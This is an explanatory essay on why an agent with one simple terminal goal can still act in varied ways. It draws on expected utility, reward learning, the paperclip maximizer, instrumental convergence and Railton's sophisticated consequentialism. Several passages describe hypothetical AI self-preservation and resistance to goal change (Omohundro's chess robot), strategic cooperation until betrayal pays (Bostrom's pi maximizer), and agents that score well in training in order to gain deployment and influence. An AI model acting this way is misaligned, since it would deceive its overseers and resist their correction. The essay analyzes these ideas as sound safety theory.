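# Why a simple terminal goal need not produce narrow or obsessive behavior

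## What "simple goal" and "narrow behavior" mean

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a person, a company or a chess program. If someone picks up her car keys so she can drive to the shop for chocolate, getting the keys is an instrumental goal, and getting the chocolate may be a terminal one.

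An agent with one simple terminal goal need not do the same thing over and over or visibly care about nothing else, because one simple goal can call for many different actions in a complicated world. This now matters in practice. Current AI models write code, console people, turn down some requests and make jokes, and it would be useful to know whether that range of behavior is evidence about their underlying goals, if they have any. The answer depends on what "simple" and "narrow" mean, and each word has more than one meaning.

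### Goals, rewards and policies

The chocolate example comes from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. In his version, the shopper has already put his keys in his pocket when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so he takes them out again. An agent keeps an instrumental goal only as long as it believes the goal serves a terminal one.

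Yudkowsky then writes the distinction down as a small decision system, with a sick sister in place of the chocolate. It has a list of outcomes (she lives, she dies), a list of actions (give her penicillin, or don't) and a table of probabilities that links the actions to the outcomes. It also has a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it: here, 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The agent scores each action A by its expected utility,

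EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(O | A),

and takes the action with the highest score. If the sister survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent gives the penicillin.

Penicillin has no entry in that utility function. Its value to the agent comes entirely from the probability table, so if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would resist the injection even though its utilities hadn't changed. Yudkowsky applies this to a creature that wants only to pass on its genes. It would eat because it expects eating to help it do that, even if it didn't value food for its own sake. Some people suppose that such a creature would starve, but by the same reasoning a driver who didn't value opening car doors for its own sake would never get into the car.

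A single utility function can combine several terminal goals. For example, an agent with three terminal goals could give points for the sister's life, a brother's life and a tidy garden, and maximize the total. People often treat "it maximizes one utility function" as if it meant "it wants one thing", but this agent wants three things.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the agent) by trial and error, the designers attach a number called the reward to each step of the agent's experience, such as +1 whenever a cleaning robot drops a piece of trash in the bin. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the usual convention that the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can expect over time, with later reward counting for somewhat less. In symbols, the agent maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between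 0 and 1. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's situation to its action, such as "if there is trash within reach, grab it". A programmer can write this rule by hand, or training can produce it. The training objective is the score that training raises, which for the robot is its total reward.

### What training rewards and what the agent wants

The convention that the agent's goal is reward works well for setting up the mathematics, but it may be false as a description of a trained program's goal. Training strengthens whatever internal mechanisms led to high-scoring actions, and quite different mechanisms can lead to the same actions.

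*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another model. An agent that wants reward itself (a "reward-seeker") would do very well in that training. So would an agent that wants something remote, such as a great many paperclips in the long run, and seeks a high score in order to be deployed and gain influence. An agent with separate motives for passing tests and pleasing the rater would also do very well, if those motives had the right weights. According to the follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), in the ideal case all of these agents behave the same way in training, but they may behave very differently outside it.

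("Wants" is shorthand here. The 2025 essay uses "motivation" for a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result, and makes no claim that the network contains a part shaped like a desire.)

This makes "single-objective agent" ambiguous. It can mean that the agent was trained on one score or that it has one terminal goal. The coding agent with the bundle of motives is single-objective only in the first sense. Conversely, developers could train a model on dozens of different scores, one for each kind of task, and end up with a reward-seeker, whose one terminal goal is to do well on whatever score is used.

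### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of an agent with one simple goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. The example dates from around 2003. In March of that year, Yudkowsky mentioned a hostile AI bent on making endless paperclips in a post to the Extropians mailing list, where futurists discussed technology. That summer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It describes a superintelligence whose "sole goal" is something arbitrary like making paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Who thought of the example first is unsettled, because Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes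 place, credited Bostrom in one version of its entry, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky.

By April 2023 the entry had a new name, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. According to its historical note, many readers had taken the story to be about people who tell a machine to make paperclips and get far more than they wanted. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary from outside and happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The readers' interpretation does fit Bostrom's version, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system. The older name therefore suits a case where programmers specify the wrong goal, and the newer one a case where the AI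 develops a goal in training that nobody specified.

### What makes a goal simple

A goal can be simple because the agent wants few things, or because the goal has a short description. These come apart easily. A collector who wants one of every stamp ever printed wants a vast number of different objects, and the description takes six words. Someone who wants only that her grandmother's village look exactly as it did in 1950 wants one thing, and could fill a library with specifying it. (One could also count the stamp collection as a single want, so even the counting is less clean than it looks.)

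Description length has a further problem, which is that it depends on the language. "Paperclip" is one word of English. American customs officers need rather more, because their government has put a special duty on paper clips from China since 1994. The definition in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Paper Clips from the People’s Republic of China* (2023) covers clips wholly of base-metal wire, galvanized or not, between 0.025 and 0.075 inches thick. It lists a dozen trade varieties, among them Jumbo clips and Marcel Gems, and it leaves out vinyl-covered clips, butterfly clips, binder clips and one brand of label clip. And after all that it still rests on the phrase "certain paper clips", so it relies on a reader who already has the concept. (Molecular squiggles, incidentally, would not count. The wire is too thin.)

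A maximizer needs an even more detailed goal, because the goal has to specify what to add up. In *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate reference page, Yudkowsky makes the agent's utility proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Under this definition, a paperclip that melts after a day is worth less than one that lasts, which the word "paperclip" alone doesn't specify.

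Computer scientists make "short description" precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in a fixed programming language. Changing the language changes that length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. This constant matters little for very long descriptions, but it can outweigh everything else for very short ones.

Some goals can be described in one language but not in another. Abel and Ho recount a theorem that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and not on its history. Suppose a robot passes through a kitchen and then a hall, switching on either a red lamp or a blue one in each, and the goal is "same color in both rooms". If the reward for each lamp depends only on the room and the color, there are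 four numbers to set. To express the goal, the totals for red-red and blue-blue must each be higher than the totals for red-blue and blue-red. But the two matching totals add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the two mismatched totals, so the matching totals cannot both be higher. This language therefore cannot express the five-word English goal at any length, unless the robot's "situation" in the hall includes which lamp it lit in the kitchen.

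How simple a goal is for an AI therefore depends on how briefly it can be stated in concepts the AI already has, and outsiders can't easily tell which concepts those are. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes reward-seeking as a simple goal. That is plausible for a model that already has a concept of its own score, but much less plausible for one that would have to build the concept from scratch.

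An agent with a short goal can still be complex. The goal might take one line to state, while the knowledge and planning that serve it take up billions of parameters. As *The behavioral selection model* points out, arguments about simplicity in this field have usually concerned the goal alone, not the configuration of the whole network that pursues it.

### What makes behavior narrow

People call behavior narrow when an agent repeats the same act, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever. They also call a person narrow who thinks and cares about only one thing, whatever he is doing. A result can also be narrow even when the work behind it is varied. A wheat farmer plants all his land with wheat, but on a given day he may be mending a tractor, arguing with the bank or reading the forecast.

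Repetition can come from the exact form of a reward, without any difference in how much the agent wants. Abel and Ho describe a runner who hopes to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets herself the extra goal of beating the previous day's time. If she rewards improvement but does not penalize slipping back, her best policy is to alternate between the two indefinitely. If the penalty for slipping back equals the reward for improving, the loop disappears and she trains for the race. Her long-term goal is the same simple one in both cases. Repetitive behavior can also accompany many goals, as when someone who wants many different things repeats one movement all day on an assembly line.

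The paperclip maximizer's results are narrow, since it turns every resource it can reach into paperclips or the means of making them, but its behavior along the way can be varied. The older wiki text describes a version with roughly human intelligence that might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them. Yudkowsky's more capable version seeks out matter and energy, builds technology for colonizing the galaxy and does whatever science that requires. It might spend a year doing physics and mining without making any paperclips.

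A paperclip maximizer can be narrow in what it cares about without being narrow in what it thinks about. A human obsessive tends to be narrow in both, so a man who cares only about his trains also keeps thinking about them. The maximizer cares only about paperclips, but it has to think about whatever stands between it and more paperclips, which at the beginning is nearly everything.

Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that even the result must be narrow. He suggests that relentless paperclip production could give rise to exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps culture as side effects, partly because rogue machines might start to evolve inside the larger system. That seems right about the process of making paperclips, and about anything that escapes the maximizer's control. It seems less plausible for the matter the maximizer does control,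 because any culture that doesn't help with production would use atoms that could be made into paperclips.

### The inference in question

The inference examined here is that if an agent's behavior is rich, its goal is not simple. "Rich" means that the agent's acts are varied and, usually, that it also shows apparent pluralism, behaving as if it valued several different things for their own sake.

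One view is that a simple goal doesn't imply narrow behavior, because a single goal calls for many kinds of action and a capable agent will take them. A rival view is that varied behavior reflects many real motives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes roughly this view when he objects to the picture of AI as monomaniacal. A third view is that there may be no goal behind the behavior at all, and a language model may just be acting out a character it has learned from text. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves open whether later training gives such models any goals beyond producing plausible text, while *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

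## The view that one goal calls for many kinds of action

What an agent does depends on the world it is in as well as on what it wants.

### Simon's ant

In "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon illustrates this view with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Simon sketches its path and shows the unlabeled sketch to a friend. It might be the track of a skier on a rocky slope, a boat sailing upwind between islands, or a student's search for the proof of a theorem.

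An ant's path across a beach is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributes this to the beach, because another small creature with the same home might well take a very similar route. He suggests that a machine of about the ant's size could do so too by following a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it can't cross. He hypothesizes that the ant is quite simple as a behaving system, and that most of the apparent complexity of its behavior reflects its environment.

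Simon then makes the same claim about human beings, with two reservations. He limits it to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and he treats what people have stored in memory as part of the environment more than as part of the person. The second reservation weakens his claim considerably, because a surgeon's memory contains years of training, and almost anyone looks simple if all of that counts as environment. It weakens an argument about goals less, because knowledge is not a goal, and an agent could know everything about metallurgy and still want only paperclips.

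But the ant can't see far ahead and mostly reacts to obstacles as it reaches them. The beach explains the bends in its path, which are a modest kind of variety, but it doesn't explain why an agent that wanted only paperclips would study chemistry or hire a lawyer.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players.

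In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes what else this robot would do. It can't win games while unplugged, so it tries to stop people from unplugging it. It wants computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It improves its search algorithms, protects its data against damage and intruders, and learns to detect deception. If someone tries to make it value checkers as well, it resists, because it would then play less chess. Since most resources are in space, it eventually has a reason to go there. It might spend a whole week on tasks like these without playing chess.

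Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, "instrumental convergence", in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its terminal goal whatever that goal was, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. (Filing a tax return helps people with many of their other goals, and nobody has a drive to do it.)

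Each item on the list covers many activities. Acquiring resources, for example, might mean mining, trading, borrowing or suing. Bostrom also warns that convergence does not make behavior easy to predict, since a very capable agent may find means no one else has thought of.

Philosophers disagree about how far the thesis holds. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad points out that a thing can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to predictions about agents with several goals, but it has much less force against an agent with only one. That agent's only reason not to rob the bank would be the risk to its goal, such as from going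 to prison or losing its suppliers, so it is more likely to pursue whatever is useful.

Thorstad also mentions, but does not press, a doubt about whether goals and their optimization are a good model of artificial agents at all. This doubt applies fully to agents with a single goal.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. He thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about what the agent wants. This makes forecasting harder, but the argument about variety requires only that one goal call for many means, whether or not other goals call for the same ones.

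A long list of useful means doesn't show that an agent would use more than one of them, because the agent might use only the most useful one.

### Dividing time among activities that need each other

Suppose a paperclip maker has 100 hours to divide among getting steel (S), getting energy (E), doing research (R) and earning the public's trust (T). It wants only paperclips, and the number it can make is

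output = S^0.4 × E^0.3 × R^0.2 × T^0.1.

Although steel has the largest exponent, an agent that cares only about output does best by dividing its time among all four activities. The best division is 40 hours on steel, 30 on energy, 20 on research and 10 on trust, which gives an output of about 27.8. Ignoring the exponents and spending 25 hours on each still gives 25, while spending 97 hours on steel and one on each of the others gives about 6.2.

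The lopsided plan does badly because the formula multiplies the inputs, so a shortage of any one limits what the others contribute. Extra time on steel raises output at a rate of 0.4 × output / S, and extra time on energy raises it at a rate of 0.3 × output / E. When the agent has spent 97 hours on steel and one on energy, a few more minutes on energy raise output about 73 times as much as the same minutes on steel. The agent gains by shifting time until the rates are equal, which happens at 40/30/20/10 for the four activities. Omohundro calls this the "resource balance principle" and applies it to computing time, memory, sense organs and the effort an agent puts into proving theorems.

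How the paperclip maker should divide its time also changes with circumstances. If it already has 40 hours' worth of steel and 60 hours left to spend, it should spend 30 on energy, 20 on research, 10 on trust and none on steel, so during that period it would seem to have no interest in metal.

Now keep the goal and change the problem, so that output is a weighted sum:

output = 0.4S + 0.3E + 0.2R + 0.1T.

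Every hour on steel now adds 0.4 to output, however many hours the agent has already spent on it, and no other activity ever adds as much. The agent's goal is the same, but its best plan is now to put all 100 hours into steel, which gives an output of 40. The balanced plan gives only 30.

Many intermediate cases are possible. Economists often use a formula with an extra number, ρ, for how easily one input can replace another:

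output = (0.4S^ρ + 0.3E^ρ + 0.2R^ρ + 0.1T^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, this is the weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes the product, and below 0 the inputs need each other even more. The best number of hours for each activity is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ), which gives these divisions:

| ρ | Steel | Energy | Research | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
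| 0.9 | 94.6 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 0 (product) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| −1 | 32.5 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 16.3 |

The agent wants one thing in every row. Its behavior goes from complete specialization to something close to an even split because the inputs replace each other less and less easily. (An agent that valued steel, energy, research and trust for their own sakes, with one of these formulas as its utility function, would divide its time in the same way.)

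Most large projects are probably nearer the bottom of the table. Steel is of little use without the energy to bend it, and neither helps much if the neighbors get a court to close the factory. But situations nearer the top are easy to construct. If someone else supplies the steel, power and permits, and the agent controls only a lever that makes one paperclip per pull, the agent will spend its time pulling the lever.

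An agent can also run out of useful things to do. Bostrom considers one whose goal is just to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might count them and check that they meet the specifications, then check again in case it made a mistake. Each check does less good than the last, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. This looks very much like an obsession, and it happens because the agent has a simple goal and almost nothing left to do about it.

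### Looking for information without curiosity

Some behavior looks as though it couldn't come from deciding how to divide up time. People poke at things, read about subjects they will never use and go for walks to see what is around the corner. If an AI did this, we would naturally conclude that it enjoyed finding things out.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent can seek out useful information without enjoying the search. Humans have an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and approve of that enjoyment. An agent with none of these traits could still work out how much a piece of information would help it.

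The paperclip maker would calculate the value of information, which Bostrom defines as the expected result of the best decisions made with the information minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. Suppose it can mine only one of two deposits. The northern one is certain to yield enough metal for 10 million paperclips. The southern one has a 30 percent chance of yielding enough for 20 million and otherwise yields enough for 2 million, an average of 7.4 million. Without more information, the agent should mine in the north and make 10 million.

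A survey that reveals what the southern deposit contains would let the agent mine there if the deposit is rich and go north if it is poor. Its expected output becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 million. The survey therefore adds 3 million paperclips in expectation, and the agent should commission it if doing so uses resources that would have made fewer than that. The agent might then spend a month studying the geology of a valley that it never mines.

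The value of information is never negative in this model, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if no possible answer would change what the agent does. If the southern deposit could never hold enough for more than 9 million paperclips, the paperclip maker would have no reason to look.

The calculation is harder when nobody can say what the benefit might be. Someone might dig in an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find treasure, and it seems unlikely that they could have calculated beforehand that digging was worthwhile. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* replies that people already have a sense of which oddities are worth a look. They get very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, slightly curious about discolored ground, and not at all curious about whether their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning. Those reactions evolved because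 they were useful. An agent could learn from past cases that some kinds of information turn out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons, and set aside time to investigate such things.

This seems right, though limited in scope. An agent that followed such a policy would investigate its surroundings, follow up small anomalies and think about apparently unimportant topics, so an observer would struggle to tell it from a curious one. The agent would stop exploring once there was nothing left worth learning. The essay doesn't claim that every AI will work this way, and it accepts that language models may come to value some of their instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

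Information also has costs, and an agent without curiosity would be quick to notice them. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. (He adds that academics can sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who have just got tenure.)

### Guarding against losses

Uncertainty also gives an agent reason to keep backups. Omohundro expects his chess robot to store copies of its data in different places, because damage is usually local, and to make copies of itself for the same reason.

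Suppose the paperclip maker has one copy of its factory design and a 10 percent chance of losing it in a fire this year. A second copy at an independent site reduces the chance of losing both to 1 percent, and a third reduces the chance of losing all three to 0.1 percent. Each copy helps much less than the one before, so at some point the agent stops making copies and spends its time on something else.

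Not every simple goal leads to this kind of hedging, however. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips is not averse to risk as such. Suppose someone repeatedly offers it a bet that doubles its holdings with a probability of 51 percent and otherwise wipes them out. Each bet raises the expected number of paperclips by 2 percent, so the agent always accepts. Over ten rounds, its expected holdings rise by 22 percent, but the probability that it still has any paperclips falls to about one in 840.

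The design is different because without it the steel, energy and workers are useless, and production stops for good. If the agent expected production to stop for good when it lost all its holdings, it would be much more careful about the bet too. So an agent with a simple goal will take precautions where one loss would make many other things useless, and may gamble recklessly where it wouldn't.

### Dealing with other agents

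An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has to deal with suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals if it isn't alone in the world. It needs to know what they want, how they will react and what they think of it. Answering letters, keeping promises, settling disputes and apologizing for noise can all help it make more paperclips. These acts are also the most likely to persuade an observer that the agent cares about people.

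Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get resources from others. An agent with one goal will use whichever of these it expects to serve that goal best. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Its best course may be to promote human welfare and act morally for as long as the circumstances favor it. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behavior will change at once.

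Other agents may refuse to sign a contract with the paperclip maker if they suspect it will break the contract as soon as doing so serves its goal. Bostrom therefore suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as an additional final goal and let others verify that it has done so. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a related strategy, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent changes its utility function so that it wants to retaliate even to its own detriment, then shows its enemies the change to deter them.

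In both cases, an agent that starts with one terminal goal ends up with two because having two serves the original goal better. Dealing with others can therefore lead an agent with one goal to behave in varied ways, but it can also give the agent a reason to adopt more goals. Which happens depends on whether others can inspect its goals or only its conduct. If they can see only its conduct, a good record of keeping promises would be enough without a second goal.

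### Keeping subgoals from ruining each other

An agent with many subgoals could still behave badly if it pursued each one as single-mindedly as its final goal. For example, it might burn a research library to get energy.

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains why an agent with a simple terminal goal need not pursue a subgoal obsessively. In principle, an agent could list every possible sequence of actions and pick the best, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. So it looks for intermediate states that usually lead to what it wants, such as being inside a car, and plans how to reach those. These subgoals simplify the calculation, and the agent should drop one when it doesn't lead to what the agent wants. A shopper could get into his car by ripping the door off with a steam shovel, but he doesn't, because he wants to be able to drive the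 car afterward.

An instrumental goal therefore comes with conditions that nobody has to write down. When the paperclip maker fetches steel, it needs the truck to survive the trip because the truck has to carry coal tomorrow. Once the agent has made its last paperclip, the truck's condition no longer matters.

The agent has more conditions to meet when it doesn't know exactly what it will need next, or when it has many crews at work. It then has reason to avoid using up shared supplies, put tools back where others expect them, keep records others can read, and leave roads open for jobs nobody has thought of yet. A crew with an hour to spare might clear a loading bay for another crew without being asked. All of this orderly, considerate behavior follows from wanting paperclips.

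However, the agent is considerate only when that serves its goal. It protects things that might be useful for its own projects. It may treat its own crews with great tact but pave over a neighbor's orchard, unless it needs the neighbor's goodwill.

### How short a description can be

Simon's claim about the ant has a mathematical counterpart. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. For an agent that follows the best possible policy in a world whose rules a computer can simulate,

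K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(world) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the goal or the world, and the goal includes how long the agent has to pursue it.

This is because a program can find the best policy using a description of the goal, a description of the world and a search routine. The routine simulates every possible policy in that world, scores the results by the goal and picks the policy with the highest score. The same routine works for every goal and every world, so its length is the constant c. Since the whole program specifies the best policy, the shortest program for that policy can't be longer.

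The inequality assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always taking the first option in alphabetical order. Without such a rule, an agent that passes a million forks where left and right are equally good could encode a novel in its choices without making fewer paperclips, and a description of its policy would have to include the novel.

In *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proves a version of this for worlds without randomness. He avoids ties by considering only the simplest of the best policies. He also counts the reward as part of the environment and lists the number of time steps separately. That number adds very little, since even a million years in seconds has only 14 digits.

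Rearranging the inequality gives

K(goal) ≥ K(policy) − K(world) − c.

If it takes a million pages to describe the behavior and a few thousand to describe the world, the goal must be complicated. But if it takes a billion pages to describe the world, the lower bound on the goal's complexity is negative, so we can't infer anything about how complex the goal is from how complex the behavior is.

The inequality holds in only one direction. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of an environment that emits an endless stream of unpredictable symbols and rewards the agent for copying each one. The environment is extremely complex, but the best policy is just "copy what you see".

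The theorem also applies only to the best policy, which no real agent follows in a world of considerable size. A trained network may contain thousands of rules of thumb that are merely good enough, and the theorem doesn't limit the length of their description. A real agent also has to learn about the world, so its program would contain initial beliefs and a rule for revising them instead of a description of the world. Most of the detail in its behavior would then come from what it observed. Simon similarly counted memory as part of the environment.

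A policy with a short description can look intricate. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so a short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end and choosing a move that leads to the best result the opponent can't prevent. Computers have done the equivalent for all positions with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The full game has more than 10^44 legal positions, and a machine that examined a trillion of them each second would need over 10^24 years to examine them all.

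The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow, because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million random digits are shallow too, because the shortest program just contains the digits and prints them. A complete table of perfect chess moves appears to be very deep, because it has a short description but the only known ways of producing the table from it take an enormous amount of computation.

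(Hernández-Orallo notes that his bound would fail for a measure of complexity that counted running time as well as length.)

A perfect chess player has one goal, to win, but pursues it through sacrifices, retreats, waiting moves and sudden attacks. A human spectator who can't follow the calculation behind these moves might see a mixture of motives and describe the player as patient, then greedy, then cruel.

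### The objection that a single end looks mad

Many people feel that a life with one goal would be deranged, however varied its activities. The philosopher John Rawls discusses the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised edition), in sections on hedonism and on "dominant ends", which are ends to which a person subordinates all other aims. Reidy explains in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* that Rawls is answering the claim that people need a dominant end before they can make sense of a rational plan of life. A dominant end is attractive because it offers a method for every choice, which is to do whatever serves that end best.

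Rawls grants that subordinating everything to one end does not, strictly speaking, violate the principles of rational choice, but he thinks it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad. Human aims are of many kinds, and sacrificing all of them to one disfigures a person for the sake of system. He also suspects that dominant ends often seem reasonable only because they are vague. For example, "serve God" is compatible with nearly any decent life until someone specifies what God wants.

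Rawls's objection is a serious one against recommending a single end to human beings, but it doesn't show that an agent with such an end would behave narrowly. Omohundro says that his chess robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", which agrees with Rawls about how the robot would strike us, but the robot would also work on finance, engineering and security.

The worry also has a practical version. According to the paradox of hedonism, people who aim directly at their own happiness tend to end up less happy than people who become absorbed in friends, work or a cause. If the same is true of other goals, an agent that constantly kept its one goal in mind would be bad at reaching it.

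The philosopher Peter Railton considers this problem in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Critics object that living by this view would estrange people from their friends and their own projects. For example, a man who visits his sick wife because he has calculated that the visit does the most good overall seems estranged from her.

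Railton's answer is the "sophisticated consequentialist". *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes this person as committed to leading a life that has the best results but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. If loving his wife for her own sake leads to better results than calculating does, by his own standard he should love her that way.

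In the notation of the penicillin example, the agent applies the expected-utility formula to motives instead of acts, looking for the set of motives M that makes the sum of U(O) × P(O | M) largest. That set need not contain only one motive. The agent keeps the original standard in the background as a check. *Regulating Aims* (2007), a philosophy blog post, quotes Railton's description of a man in a happy relationship. He may not have entered it or stayed in it to pursue happiness, but he may recognize that he wouldn't have entered it if it had seemed unlikely to make him happy.

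Railton also describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A coach advises him to think less about results and devote himself to the game. He does, and his play improves. He now plays largely because he loves tennis, but he would have given up the new approach if it hadn't helped him play better.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* uses chess to argue nearly the opposite. A player can protect her pawns without having a separate drive to do so, and she will probably play better if she isn't emotionally attached to them, because good play often means giving one up. Both examples are convincing. The tennis player has to act within a fraction of a second, and thinking about the score interferes with his strokes. The chess player has time to work out what each pawn is worth in the current position, and an attachment to pawns would only bias her judgment.

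An AI with plenty of time to think in private is more like the chess player. It could keep its one goal in view without getting nervous, so the paradox of hedonism gives it little reason to acquire new motives. An AI is more like the tennis player if it has to act quickly, or if others will trust it only when they can see that it cares about something besides paperclips. A single standard might well lead such an AI to behave in rich and balanced ways, but it would do so by giving the AI several real motives. Railton's player, likewise, really does love tennis, as someone watching him might conclude.

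## The view that varied behavior reflects many real motives

Railton's tennis player comes to love tennis because loving it helps him win. Some people think most minds with varied behavior are like him. On this view, a mind that seems to value several things for their own sake usually does, even if the process that shaped it used only one criterion.

The main evidence for this view comes from animals, including humans. They are the only minds we know well whose behavior is varied enough to raise the question, and they all seem to have several drives rather than one goal that everything they do serves. Training an AI on one score could likewise give it many drives, and the AI could also pick up motives from human writing.

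### Many drives from one criterion

Natural selection spreads genes according to a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism adds to later generations, by having offspring and by helping relatives. If humans had this criterion as their terminal goal, they would value food, sex and friendship only as means to it, as the paperclip maker values steel.

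People don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness as a goal. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People also feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, because the brain makes sex pleasant whether or not it could lead to a child.

Another of his essays, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), takes its title from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Its main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago both were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants, so the liking spread. Both are now cheap and often harmful, but people still like them. Someone whose deliberate goal was to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she was starving. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds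 maximized fitness, people who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins might begin to find lettuce delicious.

Yudkowsky compares evolved traits to a screwdriver. The purpose of turning screws exists only in the designer's mind, and a Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape when someone tries it on a flat-head screw. Similarly, the history of who had more children explains why people have taste buds, but the taste buds contain no record of that history and no goal of producing more children.

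Selection produced many drives partly because it works on averages over many lives. Tooby and Cosmides note that selection can't tailor an individual's behavior to her particular situation. It can only spread tendencies that usually worked. Another reason is that a person who wanted only to spread her genes would have to know what genes are and work out how each meal affects the number of her great-grandchildren. A hungry person can eat without knowing any of this, and she learns within hours whether the meal satisfied her hunger.

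Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts simple organisms, which have fixed behaviors such as growing toward light, with more complicated animals, which have drives like hunger and work out for themselves how to satisfy them. No gene contains instructions for opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Human behavior is therefore varied both because people have many drives and because satisfying each drive calls for many different actions.

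People have known about genes for over a century, but hardly anyone has responded by donating regularly to sperm banks. Learning what evolution selects for didn't make it their goal, because they already had other motives, which determined how they used the information.

Human evolution is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants many others, but it is weaker evidence that training an AI will do so. Early humans couldn't have wanted to maximize their fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model has read a great deal about scores, grades and rewards before anyone starts rewarding it, so it lacks one of the main obstacles to wanting the very thing it is selected for.

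### What a reward does to a network

The researcher Alex Turner makes a similar argument about AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce reward-seekers, which he calls "reward optimizers". Given a choice between the reward for eating pizza without the pizza and the pizza without the reward, a reward optimizer would reliably choose the reward.

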